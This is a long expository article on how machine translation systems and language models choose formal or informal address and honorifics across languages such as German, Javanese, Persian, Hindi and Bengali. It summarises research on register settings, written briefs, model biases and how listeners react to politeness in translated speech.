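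A system that ignored the setting would average 50% across formal and informal requests, because every failure on one would be a success on the other. The researchers' models averaged 82% on the kinds of conversation they had trained on and 73% on customer service calls. The customer service average combines very uneven results. In French, the model followed 98% of formal requests but only 13% of informal ones, since it had learned to be formal in such calls.

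The scoring method's labels matched those of professional translators about 90% of the time, but it recognised only 64% of the outputs the translators had labelled formal or informal. For Japanese, it recognised about half. A translation system could improve its score by avoiding "you" in difficult sentences, since those sentences would then be left out of the score.

Wiśniewski, Rostek and Nowakowski (2024), in *FAME-MT Dataset*, used classifiers to label 11.2 million translations from 15 European languages into eight as formal or informal. Each of the 112 language pairs has 50,000 examples of each kind. The labels are least reliable for Polish, where the classifier was right 79% of the time in tests, compared with at least 97% for German, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese.

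In the same study, only 39% of the formal translations had formal sources, and 40% of the informal translations had informal sources. Random labelling would give 33%. The true agreement on pronouns is probably higher, because many source sentences address nobody and the English labels depend on vocabulary. In one pair, 83% of the formal Dutch translations had formal French sources. Still, a system that copied the source's register would often choose the wrong form, which is a good reason to have a setting.

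### Switches, house styles and defaults

DeepL's translator lets paying customers choose between automatic, formal and informal settings. The formal and informal settings override the source's formality, while the automatic setting, which is the default, detects it and applies it to the translation. The FAME-MT figures cast doubt on the automatic approach, which also has little to detect in a sentence like "Can you send it today?"

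DeepL's formality setting changes word choice as well as pronouns. On DeepL's example page, "Thank you for using DeepL Pro!" becomes *dass Sie DeepL Pro verwenden* on the formal setting and *dass du DeepL Pro benutzt* on the informal one, with a different verb for "use". The setting works for Dutch, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. For Japanese, it offers a choice between plain and polite. Other companies sell similar controls to software developers. According to Machine Translate's *Formality*, a community reference page, these controls don't usually cover every language a service translates.

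Large companies make the same choice for their own products in style guides. Microsoft, for example, publishes localization guides language by language. Such a guide is easy to write for Swedish, but one for Spanish also has to say which country it is for. (A company may want a different rule for how its assistant addresses its own users.)

If nobody sets a rule for register, the system follows the patterns in its training data. Nădejde and colleagues had professional translators label 300 outputs per language from each of two commercial systems.

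| Target language | System A: formal | System A: informal | System B: formal | System B: informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 46% | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Spanish | 27% | 67% | 28% | 66% |
| French | 69% | 25% | 73% | 19% |
| Hindi | 82% | 3% | 88% | 5% |
| Italian | 4% | 75% | 1% | 93% |
| Japanese | 29% | 42% | 74% | 2% |

The other outputs were neutral, inconsistent or missing a necessary marker. These systems are now four years old, but the table shows what a user gets without a deliberate default. Italian customers would nearly always have received the familiar form, and Hindi-speaking customers the polite form. The two systems disagreed sharply about Japanese. German is the worst case for a long document, because a system that translated a letter sentence by sentence at those rates would probably mix *du* and *Sie*.

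### Describing the situation instead

A language model can also take a brief in ordinary words, much as Nord's translators do. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested this on translations from English into more than 50 languages. They studied French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese in more depth, with 504 sentences per language. Gemini 3 Flash drafted a short instruction for each sentence from notes on its context, and a person revised it. The main translators were Google's open-weight Gemma models with 4, 12, 27 and 31 billion parameters.

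One sentence was "I am glad that you agree", a sarcastic message between two female friends. A Gemma model translated it as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord* without the instruction and as *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement* with it. The second version has the right pronoun and sounds like a friend, but it adds *finalement* ("in the end"), which isn't in the English.

A language model gave each translation one score out of 100 for preserving the meaning and another for adaptedness, or how well it suited the audience and purpose. Averaged over the five languages, instructions raised adaptedness by 11.1 points for the 12-billion model, 9.1 for the 27-billion one and 10.2 for the 31-billion one. Meaning scores rose by two to four points. Across the 50-odd languages, the 27-billion model gained an average of 16.9 points in adaptedness, and all but one language benefited. Arabic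 and Japanese gained 20 to 28 points, while French, Italian and Dutch gained 13 to 16. Conversation gained 16.5 points and how-to guides gained 2.5.

The judge always saw the instruction, but the translator without one could not know that a message was sarcastic. The gain therefore measures how much the information helps a model that can use it. One native speaker per language also rated 160 translations. Their adaptedness scores correlated well with the judge's in French (0.82) but only moderately in Khmer (0.54), so the Khmer results deserve less confidence.

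In Javanese, instructions raised the smallest model's rate of complete failures from 7.0% to 45.5%. Mostly it answered in the wrong language, such as Indonesian, or replied to a question it should have translated. When it did produce a translation, the instruction improved adaptedness by 14.7 points. Merx and colleagues then trained the small model on translations by the 27-billion-parameter model, which cut the failure rate to 4.0%. Training on Ukrainian alone cut it to 7.6%, which suggests that the model had mainly needed practice in following instructions.

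For the 27-billion-parameter model, however, instructions lowered scores in all five languages on two standard metrics: XCOMET-XL, a neural network that rates translations, and ChrF++, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation. These human translations were often rather formal, so a casual version matched them less well. The smallest model's XCOMET-XL score in Javanese rose from 0.625 to 0.707, even though nearly half its outputs were failing.

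The metrics may have been partly right about the larger models. When the judge saw only the source and the translation, it rated meaning 2.3 points lower for French translated with the instruction than for French translated without it, and 3.4 points lower for Khmer. Adaptedness still rose when the judge saw the instruction but not the source. An instruction to be casual seems to make the translation less faithful as well as change its tone.

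#### Is a description as good as a tag?

In an appendix, Merx and colleagues compared two ways to set the register, using the CoCoA-MT sentences extended to eight languages. A plain request for a formal or informal register scored 95.0%, and a description of the situation that never named a register scored 93.1%. A system that ignored the request or description would score 50%, so the description achieved 96% of the request's improvement over chance.

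That figure comes from the researchers' second attempt. They first described the formal chat setting as a public discussion forum between two people who had just met. The 27-billion Gemma model then used the formal register in 7% of the German outputs that the metric could score and about 2% of the Spanish and Italian ones, compared with 90% in Hindi and 72% in Japanese. The researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference, where formality is more widely expected, and reported both results.

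The failure is arguably the better evidence for briefs. Strangers on a German forum tend to say *du*, while Hindi and Japanese speakers mark respect to strangers in the grammar, so the model may have followed local custom where the test accepted only one answer for all languages. Someone who chooses a "formal" setting has to know that custom already, while someone who describes the forum can leave it to the model.

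Describing the situation worked less well in Javanese than in French. In a separate test, the researchers split the instructions into a description ("a conversation between two female friends") and a directive ("use casual, colloquial language"). For French, either half alone gave about two thirds of the full gain in adaptedness. For Javanese, the directive gave 79% of the gain and the description 42%, presumably because the model had learned less about how Javanese friends talk.

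#### Briefs for investors

Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, found a similar gap between human judgments and metrics. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 Japanese companies and compared five English versions of each: the company's own, one from Google Translate, one from GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, one from GPT-4o with a brief about purpose, readers and tone, and the Google version revised by GPT-4o with the same brief.

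Two bilingual experts counted weighted errors, and 18 English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as finance, ranked the versions by appeal. Both groups preferred the revised version overall. The experts found the most errors in the companies' own translations. COMETKiwi, an automatic metric, ranked Google Translate first and the companies' versions last.

The brief itself seems to have contributed only part of this. One expert scored GPT-4o's errors at 0.70 with the brief and 1.04 without it, but the other scored them at 1.29 and 1.28. Readers slightly preferred the version with the brief. The companies' translations also contained plain mistakes, which no brief would have prevented. English doesn't have a formal and an informal "you" to choose between, so the study tests tone and audience but not forms of address, which Merx and colleagues' study also covers.

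### Who writes the brief?

A marketing department can spend an afternoon writing instructions for thousands of pages, but, as Merx and colleagues acknowledge, someone translating one email is unlikely to write any. They didn't measure how often people write instructions, but users of the Logovista program rarely used the controls it gave them.

Their solution is to have the model write the brief. The model reads the English paragraph, describes the setting, audience and tone in a few words, and then translates the sentence with that description as the instruction. This gave 80% of the gain in adaptedness from the curated instructions for the 31-billion Gemma model and 71% for the 27-billion one. Giving the 27-billion model the paragraph without this step lowered adaptedness by 2.3 points. The researchers read some of the 31-billion model's written reasoning and found that it tended to start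 with a draft translation and then go over single words, without addressing who would read it.

This fits Pilault and colleagues' finding that PaLM did better when it settled the formality before translating. Newer models may need less help, since GPT-5.4 gained 2.9 points from the paragraph alone, but it gained 10.4 from the curated instructions. But a brief that the model writes for itself is still inferred from the text, so it will contain any mistake the model makes about the relationship. The brief would be more useful if the system showed it to the user, who could correct "message to a client" to "message to my sister" without knowing any French.

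### Where one setting is not enough

Like the question "Formal or informal?", a binary switch offers too few options for Korean or Javanese. Neither language appears on DeepL's list. Even CoCoA-MT, which collected a third, respectful Japanese version of some sentences, used only two levels in its experiments. Formal Polish usually requires *pan* for a man or *pani* for a woman, as Wiśniewski and colleagues point out, so a system set to "formal" may still have to guess the person's gender. A written brief can include such details, provided the model is good enough at the language to act on them.

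A single register setting works poorly for a text with several speakers, even in German. Sennrich and colleagues measured quality on their subtitle lines with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a human translation. The model scored 20.7 with no setting, 17.9 with every line set to polite, and 20.2 with every line set to informal. It scored 23.9 when the researchers set each line to match the register of the human translation.

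A translator could list who says *du* to whom in a film, and a system could follow the list. Someone would have to watch the film first, and any pair who switch forms partway through would need a second entry. Merx and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each sentence its own instruction. This is practical in an experiment, but not for a two-hour film unless the model writes the instructions.

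Defaults matter most for people who don't know there is anything to change. An English speaker who has never heard of *Sie* won't look for a formality menu, and on DeepL would have to pay to use it. Without an instruction, a model's formality also varies with the subject. In Merx and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was formal in 78% of the German customer service sentences that could be scored, but in only 11% of those from casual chats. Both defaults are sensible on average, but neither helps someone writing casually to a future father-in-law.

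A company that sets the default register for millions of users has more influence over manners than any style guide for a single product. It could at least publish the default for each language and region, and show it beside the translation in words such as "written as to a stranger". A user who knows nothing about German pronouns would then notice that the register was wrong for a message to a friend.

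## Whether a model can infer the relationship from context

A default such as "written as to a stranger" is a guess about the relationship, and the argument between the four positions depends largely on how often such guesses are wrong. Very rare errors favour making the guess without comment, and more frequent ones favour adding a note or asking a question.

To guess the right form, a system must infer the relationship between the speaker and the listener, and it must have learned which form speakers of the language use in that relationship. If the system asks the user, the answer can supply only the relationship.

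### How predictable people are

Human translators' performance is a realistic upper limit for a model's. In *A Multivariate Study of T/V Forms in European Languages*, Levshina (2017) examined whether subtitlers in ten European languages used T or V for 243 lines containing a singular "you" or "yourself" in the English subtitles of nine films. The French subtitles used V in 152 of these lines and T in 71, while the Swedish ones used V in 66 and T in 159. In the remaining lines, the subtitlers used no form of "you", as when "I thank you, sir" became *Merci, monsieur*.

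Levshina used the films to record fifteen facts about each line, including the characters' ages, sexes and social classes, how they knew each other, whether one had power over the other, and whether they were in an office. An algorithm then built a decision tree for each language by finding the fact most strongly associated with the choice between T and V, splitting the lines into two groups by that fact, and repeating the process within each group until no remaining fact made a statistically significant difference.

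The relationship between the characters affected the choice of T or V in every language except Swedish. Relatives and friends got T more often, and strangers and acquaintances got V more often. Languages differed on the relationships in between, such as colleagues. Bulgarian and Finnish treated colleagues as T relationships, as did Dutch, Greek and Polish when the listener wasn't of a higher class. French, German, Russian and Spanish grouped them with strangers. A system that can infer that two people work together therefore also needs the language's convention to choose a form, since Bulgarian favors T between colleagues and French favors V.

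Other facts mattered only in some languages. Listeners of a higher social class got more V in five of the ten languages. Children and young people got more T in French, German, Greek, Russian and Spanish. French and Swedish subtitlers used more V in scenes set before 1968, so they were applying the manners of the period as well as their own. Power over the other person, as with a boss or a hostage-taker, didn't appear in any of the ten trees. That is surprising given Brown and Gilman's account, though social class and relationship type may have accounted for some of its effect.

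The trees show which facts matter, but little about how often those facts would predict the right form. The easy cases are close family at one end and officials and shop staff at the other. Between them is what Levshina calls a grey zone, where speakers of the same language differ. She cites interviews in which *du* between colleagues was more common in Vienna than in Mannheim, and least common in Leipzig. One person may also use both forms with the same listener. Two officers in a Russian novel say *vy* when they discuss tactics and *ty* when they talk about women back in their quarters.

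Sometimes the fact that would settle the matter isn't in the text at all. In the pilot episode of the television series *House M.D.*, the Slovak translator had Dr House and his boss say T to each other, and the Czech translator had them say V. Later episodes reveal that the two went to the same university and had an affair. Levshina concludes that the Czech translator didn't know this. Neither would a model that had only the pilot's script, however capable it was. (A current model might know the whole series from its training data, but it won't know the history of two people who write to each other privately.)

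The writer's aims also affect register. *Beyond politeness* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied Japanese users who were looking for friendship, a long-term partner or a brief encounter. Polite endings made up 64.5% of the forms they used, but individuals varied widely and many mixed polite and plain styles. Users who wanted friendship were significantly more likely to choose polite endings, although the effect weakened if they also wanted a long-term relationship. A system that assumed friendly people write in the plain style would have guessed wrong, and the relationship alone wasn't enough to infer the style.

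### Models that already know the relationship

Most tests of language models on honorifics tell the model who the speakers are, so they don't measure whether it can infer this from context. They are still informative, because a model that chooses the wrong level even with that information would do no better after asking the user for it.

Javanese is a hard case. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) covers the four levels that modern speakers mainly use. *Ngoko* is the plain level, for equals and juniors. *Ngoko alus* adds respectful words to it. *Krama* has its own vocabulary and suits strangers and people of higher status, and *krama alus* adds more honorifics for people of much higher status. In a sentence about a Mrs Haiti going to buy sugar, "buy" is *tuku* in ngoko, *tumbas* in krama and *mundhut* in both alus levels.

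The researchers wrote 160 scenarios, each with a topic and two people of known status. For example, a student talking to a teacher should use krama alus, and the teacher may answer in ngoko. Seven models wrote one line for each person. A small classifier, which had labelled 95.65% of test sentences correctly, then identified the speech level of every line.

The models chose the right level for the first speaker in 41 to 49% of the scenarios and for the second speaker in 55 to 60%. GPT-4o scored 43% and 60%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46% and 60%. The models did better on the second speaker's lines only at the ngoko level, so the higher score probably reflects a habit of writing ngoko, which was right more often for the person replying. Adding written guidelines on when to use each level didn't consistently improve the scores. The main results include no score for Javanese speakers on the same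 scenarios, so it is unclear how many of the levels marked wrong a native speaker would also have chosen.

Other parts of the study suggest that the models struggled with Javanese as much as with social judgment. GPT-4o correctly named the level of a sentence 53.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%, while a program that looked the words up in a dictionary was right 88.4% of the time. GPT-4o identified no ngoko alus sentences correctly. When it had to rewrite ngoko sentences as ngoko alus, its output resembled the correct version less than the untouched original did (a BLEU score of 23.7 against 30.3). Farhansyah and colleagues think the likely cause is training data, because most collections of Javanese text are mainly ngoko.

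A system like this needs more Javanese data or a check on its output. A simple check, like the dictionary program, could look up the words in a message meant to be krama alus and send any ngoko back to the model.

Japanese has far more written material for models to learn from. Liu, 石垣 and colleagues (2025), in *JaSocial*, built a test from 1,200 emails written by people, 200 for each of six relationships:

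- teacher to student, and employee to subordinate
- student to professor, and employee to superior
- student to friend, and employee to colleague

Annotators labelled each sentence by what it does, such as thanking or requesting, and by the honorifics it contains. In one email, a student who has forgotten what homework is due the next day begs a friend for help in four short informal sentences, two of them apologies. A model's email gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches the usual pattern for the relationship between sender and recipient. When a student writes to a teacher with a question, for example, the expected pattern has mostly humble forms, with requests and thanks.

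Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026) used this framework in *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* and concluded that current models are still limited in capturing cultural nuance. But the score favours typical emails. A student who has worked with a professor for six years may have good reason to write more warmly than the average student, and a model that did so on the student's behalf would lose points. The test measures whether a model knows what is normal between two kinds of people. That is the right starting point for a default, but it can't show that the model has understood a particular pair.

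### Politeness with no marker to look for

A program can look for the words that show respect in French or Javanese, but no particular word marks Persian *taarof*. In this system of ritual politeness, people offer things they may not expect the other person to accept, refuse things they want, and play down compliments. An Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

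*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) contains 450 role-play scenarios, based on academic and cultural descriptions of taarof and reviewed by five native speakers. Custom calls for taarof in about 70% of them, and it would be out of place in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a special tea for everyone should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful. The model has to use rank, setting and the kind of offer to tell such cases apart.

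The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian. They also gave 30 scenarios to three groups of eleven people. Heritage speakers are people whose family language is Persian.

| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
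| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had no background in Persian culture. Their high scores in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, since a model that took every offer at face value would do well there. Native speakers scored 81.8%, so the expected answer isn't the only one an Iranian might give.

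Being polite in general didn't help much. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies in these scenarios as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed the custom. For example, thanking the taxi driver warmly and getting out is polite by most standards, but it leaves the driver unpaid.

The same models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o gained 33 points, while the two smaller models gained 11 to 13. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that an English prompt didn't bring out, even when the prompt included the Iranian setting. Twelve worked examples raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6% on a set of test scenarios. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score.

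A system can translate every word of the driver's offer correctly and still mislead a tourist, because English has no equivalent ritual and, without a note, "Be my guest this time" reads as a free ride. A note is more useful here than for almost any pronoun, since the tourist would act differently after reading "Drivers often say this out of politeness and still expect to be paid." The system can write that note only if it has recognised the offer as taarof.

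GPT-4 judged the replies, and its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. Each scenario covers only one reply, whereas real taarof can go back and forth several times.

### How much has changed

The models that Farhansyah and Gohari Sadr tested came out in 2024. As of December 2026 they are several generations old, so their scores are a poor estimate of what a current system would get. There is reason to expect improvement, because in the taarof experiments, prompts in Persian, a few examples and a modest amount of training each closed a large part of the gap.

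Newer results on simpler choices support the same conclusion. In the 2026 tests by Merx and colleagues, a Gemma model that was given a description of the situation chose the wrong register in only about 7% of the outputs that could be scored. Under the hypothetical penalties used earlier, that error rate is too high for the model to choose a register without telling the user, but flagging the choice would be enough.

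Merx and colleagues told the model what the situation was, though, whereas a translation system often has to work it out from the text. Better models should learn which form a Bulgarian uses with a colleague, and perhaps even ngoko alus. They can also pick up more of the clues in a text, such as a nickname or a reference to last summer's holiday. But they still can't infer a relationship if the text has no clues to it, unless the system also has the user's earlier emails or answers.

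Choosing a politeness form without comment has probably become safer in languages with two forms and plenty of written text, when the message or its history shows who the people are. For short messages with no history, the case for adding a note or asking a question is about as strong as before. In Javanese, the system may do better for now to tell the user that it could get the level wrong.

### Who gets the respectful form

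When the context doesn't settle which form to use, a system can also rely on what it knows about a type of person. This can be tested in Hindi and Bengali, which mark respect towards people spoken about as well as people spoken to. To translate "She is a doctor" into Hindi, a translator must choose between *Ve chikitsak haĩ*, which honours the doctor, and *Vah chikitsak hai*, which doesn't.

*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined when Wikipedia's volunteer editors use honorifics in Hindi and Bengali. Wikipedia's editing guidelines don't say when to use them, so the pattern comes from the editors' own habits. The study collected a little over 10,000 articles in each language, nearly all about real people, with some about gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o read each article's opening paragraph and labelled the subject's age, gender,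 fame and origin, and whether the paragraph used honorific forms. In samples of 100 articles, its honorific labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali, so small differences in the Bengali figures mean little.

Honorifics appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds of an honorific when the others stay the same. A positive number in the table means the attribute raises the odds.

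| The subject is | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| famous and admired | +0.79 | +0.90 |
| infamous | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| over 60 | +0.30 | +0.92 |
| under 18 | −0.84 | −0.61 |
| male | +0.45 | +0.42 |
| female | −0.34 | +0.23 |
| from the speakers' own culture | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| from another culture | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Some of these patterns are what any Hindi speaker would expect. Elders get honorifics more often than children, and both Hindi and Bengali editors withhold them from R. E. Dyer, the British officer responsible for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre of 1919. The differences by gender and origin are less comfortable. In Hindi, about 82% of articles on men use honorifics, compared with 68% of articles on women. In Bengali, the figures are 88% and 85%. The activist Malala Yousafzai gets honorifics in Bengali Wikipedia but not in Hindi, and Lord Lytton, a British viceroy of India, gets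 none in either.

The analysis left out profession and social class, so part of the gap between men and women may come from the kinds of men and women who have articles. If more of the men are statesmen and more of the women are young actors, some of the apparent effect of gender would be an effect of rank. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is much wider in Hindi than in Bengali, and the two collections have almost the same proportions of men and women and of admired people.

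#### What happens on the way through English

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested six language models. Each wrote a paragraph in Hindi or Bengali about a person with listed attributes, such as "famous", "female" and "modern". In another version, the model wrote the paragraph in English and then translated it. The table gives the share of paragraphs that used honorifics when the prompt included the person's name.

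| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, through English | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2, an Indian model | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |

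When GPT-4o wrote directly in Bengali, it used honorifics almost exactly as often as Wikipedia's editors. When it translated its own English into Bengali, the share fell by more than 36 percentage points. In each language, five of the six models used fewer honorifics when translating from English than when writing directly. The subject was the same and the translation prompt repeated the name, so the models could still tell who the person was. They seem to have followed the English sentence, where "he" and "she" don't mark respect, and made little use of what they knew about the subject.

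The results were more erratic with invented characters and no name in the prompt. GPT-4o's share in Bengali still fell, from 89.1% to 48.0%, but Gemma's rose from 15.4% to 86.8%. These figures vary too much to support a rule, and these models too are old. Still, the pattern for named people suggests a risk for multilingual assistants that draft in English first. Such an assistant may know that its subject is an elderly professor and then write about her in Bengali as if she were a child. It could avoid much of this by writing in Bengali from the start, or by choosing the form of respect before it translates. PaLM similarly did better when it settled the formality first.

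The models' use of honorifics differed from that of Wikipedia's editors. When writing directly in Hindi about named people, Qwen 2.5 favoured men over women more strongly than the editors did. GPT-4o slightly favoured women, and it used honorifics more often for foreigners than for Indians.

#### Accurate and still objectionable

Suppose a system has learned the editors' habits and has to translate "She is a doctor" into Hindi. Gender alone wouldn't change its best guess, since most Hindi articles on women use honorifics too. But the plain form is more common for women than for men, and also for people who are young or foreign, so the system could choose it for a young foreign woman when it wouldn't for a young foreign man. Each such guess might improve the system's score against Wikipedia, but it would deny a woman a courtesy that the system grants a man in the same position.

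The improved score is a weak defence of leaving out the respectful form, because an honorific is a way of treating the doctor rather than a report of a fact about her. The prediction that Hindi editors would leave it out may be correct, but it gives nobody else a reason to do the same. The English writer expressed no view on how much respect she deserves, yet Hindi readers will take the plain form as the writer's own choice.

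It also isn't clear which usage the system should match. Mukherjee and colleagues found that newspapers use honorifics for nearly everybody, partly because they write about prominent people and partly because editors insist on respectful language. On social media, cricket fans who normally use honorifics for their players drop them after a defeat. A system that matched newspapers would treat the young foreign doctor differently from one that matched Wikipedia, so someone has to choose which usage to follow, and that choice is partly about manners.

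A serious objection is that honorifics depend on social attributes, so a system that ignored all of them would have to use the same form for a schoolboy and his headmaster. Levshina's subtitlers relied on age and class too. I think the acceptable cues are the ones speakers would give as reasons to the person concerned. People openly say "you're older than me" or "you were my teacher" to explain why they use a respectful form. Few would tell the doctor that they left it out because she is a woman or a foreigner, even if that was the reason.

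It is harder to say how a system should use a person's reputation. An editor who withholds honorifics from Dyer presumably does so deliberately and would defend the choice. If a translation system withheld them from a living politician because its training data suggested the person was disliked, it would add a judgment to an English text that may have been neutral. The system should follow the tone of the text. If the English is contemptuous, a plain form may be the faithful translation.

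An attribute such as gender can also lead a model to the expected answer for a bad reason. Gohari Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of taarof scenarios that differed only in whether the other person was a man or a woman, with the same expected reply in both. GPT-4o gave that reply 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner, and custom requires her friend to insist on paying instead. GPT-4o did insist, explaining that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although the scenario did not identify the friend as a man. An accuracy score would count this reply as correct, but the same reasoning would fail if both friends were women.

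Earlier research suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women, and the researchers leave open whether the models reflect this difference or distort it. For deployed systems, they recommend letting users control how the system adapts instead of making assumptions about users' backgrounds.

In Hindi and Bengali, a default can avoid most of the problem with little downside. Mukherjee and colleagues asked native speakers which form they would use in an article for a general audience. They preferred honorifics for 81% of a Hindi sample and 91% of a Bengali one, somewhat more often than Wikipedia's editors used them, although they often disagreed with each other about individual subjects. A system that uses honorifics for every adult in formal writing will therefore match most careful writers most of the time without considering anybody's gender or origin. It can switch to the plain form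 when the text or the user gives a reason, for example that the doctor is a character in a children's story or that she is the writer's little sister.

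## What a wrong or missing form costs

The earlier calculation used invented penalties for a wrong form, but experiments with human listeners and readers give some idea of the real ones. Most of these experiments come from courts, which have a practical reason to care how a translated witness sounds, and from Dutch recruitment and advertising, where a writer can change the pronoun and nothing else in the message.

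The harm can also fall on different people. A French client who gets *tu* from a stranger may take offence, and the stranger, who only wrote "you", may seem rude. If a supplier meant to be cold and the translation is friendly, the buyer misses a warning. Anyone who knows software was involved may wonder whether the writer or the software chose the pronoun.

### What jurors made of a witness

For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson spent seven months in American courts and recorded 114 hours of proceedings with Spanish interpreters. The interpreters often changed the manner of an answer, mostly without realising it. When one defendant said *Es una casa chica* ("It's a small house"), the interpreter said "Well, it's a small house." *Remaining impartial*, an Open University lesson for language students, gives another typical example: the witness says "No" and the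 interpreter says "No, sir."

Berk-Seligson tested whether such changes matter using the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same content in different styles, so any difference in their ratings should come from the style. Mock jurors heard a witness testify politely in Spanish and an interpreter translate the testimony into English. One English version kept the witness's politeness markers and the other left them out. The jurors rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness was.

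The jurors as a whole rated the witness higher on all four measures when the interpreter kept the polite forms. The witness was equally polite in both versions, so the interpreter's omission alone made the witness seem less credible and less able.

Jurors who understood Spanish also rated the witness in the polite version as more competent and intelligent but, unlike the other jurors, not as more convincing or trustworthy. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, suspects that their ratings of competence and intelligence were about the interpreter, since they could hear her leaving words out. If so, understanding the original protected them from misjudging the witness. People who use a translation app nearly always lack this protection because they don't understand the original.

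Hale also points out that *señor* is a weaker word than "sir". Spanish speakers use it much more often, mostly to get someone's attention, so an interpreter who says "sir" every time may make a witness sound more deferential than they were. The experiment shows that jurors respond to polite words in English, but not which English version represented the witness more fairly. An added "sir" can mislead a jury as much as a missing one, but it harms the other side in the case.

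#### "Sir" helps and "perhaps" hurts

In court, the English substitutes for a lost honorific had opposite effects on how a witness was rated. *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions* (Tang, 2023) summarises Berk-Seligson's related experiments. A very formal English version raised the witness's ratings on all four qualities, as the polite one had, but a version with hedges lowered them.

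Hedges may also affect verdicts. In *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000), Hispanic jurors heard a prosecution witness. When the witness testified through an interpreter, 47% voted to convict if the English had no hedges or hesitations, and 34% if it did. These hedges expressed doubt more than courtesy, but a juror can't easily tell the two apart. A system that translates a very polite Japanese statement with "I would perhaps say that" could make a respectful witness sound uncertain. For testimony, "sir" or a formal sentence is the safer way to show respect.

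Ordinary conversation is a poor guide to how listeners judge interpreted speech. Formality and politeness both helped Berk-Seligson's interpreted witnesses. In experiments without interpreters, however, the anthropologist William O'Barr found that jurors thought less of witnesses who spoke in an exaggeratedly correct style, and he counted frequent politeness among the features of "powerless" speech.

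Hale's experiments suggest that an interpreter can avoid most of this distortion. She first analysed 1,379 answers from seventeen Australian court cases and found that interpreters did not consistently raise or lower the witness's style. Some added hesitations, others removed them, and some did both at random. She then had mock jurors rate testimony from four witnesses. Spanish speakers rated the original, and English speakers rated one of three English versions: the court interpreter's, a polished version without hesitations and other "powerless" features, or an accurate version that reproduced them.

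The polished version earned the best ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence. The accurate version earned almost the same ratings from English speakers as the original had from Spanish speakers. Hale calls for larger samples and other language pairs. The features she reproduced were mainly hesitations and repetitions, which English also has, so Korean verb endings would be a harder test. Still, the result is a good argument against letting a system polish everyone's English, which helps the witness but misrepresents to the jury how the witness spoke.

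### A stranger's pronoun

Dutch has a formal "you", *u*, and an informal one, *jij* (unstressed *je*). In *The effect of the use of T and V pronouns in Dutch*, De Hoop, Levshina and Segers (2023) tested how the choice of pronoun affects a job applicant's view of a company. They wrote emails from four fictitious recruiters, two inviting the reader to an interview and two rejecting the reader. The 172 participants, whose average age was 37, read either the formal or the informal versions and rated each recruiter and company on five scales.

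Readers preferred the formal emails, but the effect was small. It did not depend on whether the news was good or bad, or on the reader's age, gender or education. The age result is surprising, because people often assume that younger readers dislike formality. A translation system choosing a pronoun for a Dutch recruiter could therefore use *u* for every applicant, regardless of age.

In *Pronouns of address and donations*, Sadowski and de Hoop showed 220 people a charity appeal and found that using the informal pronoun made them more willing to donate, particularly if they were altruistic. *You Can Help Us!* gives the full results. The estimated effect of the pronoun alone was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 1.46, which includes zero. The estimated increase in that effect with altruism was 1.71, with an interval from 0.27 to 3.16. The informal pronoun therefore seems to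 have worked on people who were already inclined to give, and the evidence that it affected anyone else is weak.

In *Can You Make a Difference?*, Dutch readers also thought better of advertisements whose slogans used the informal pronoun. The researchers measured attitudes to the product, intention to buy and price estimates as well, but they highlight the effect on attitudes to the advertisement. Liking a slogan a little more does not necessarily mean that a reader will buy the product.

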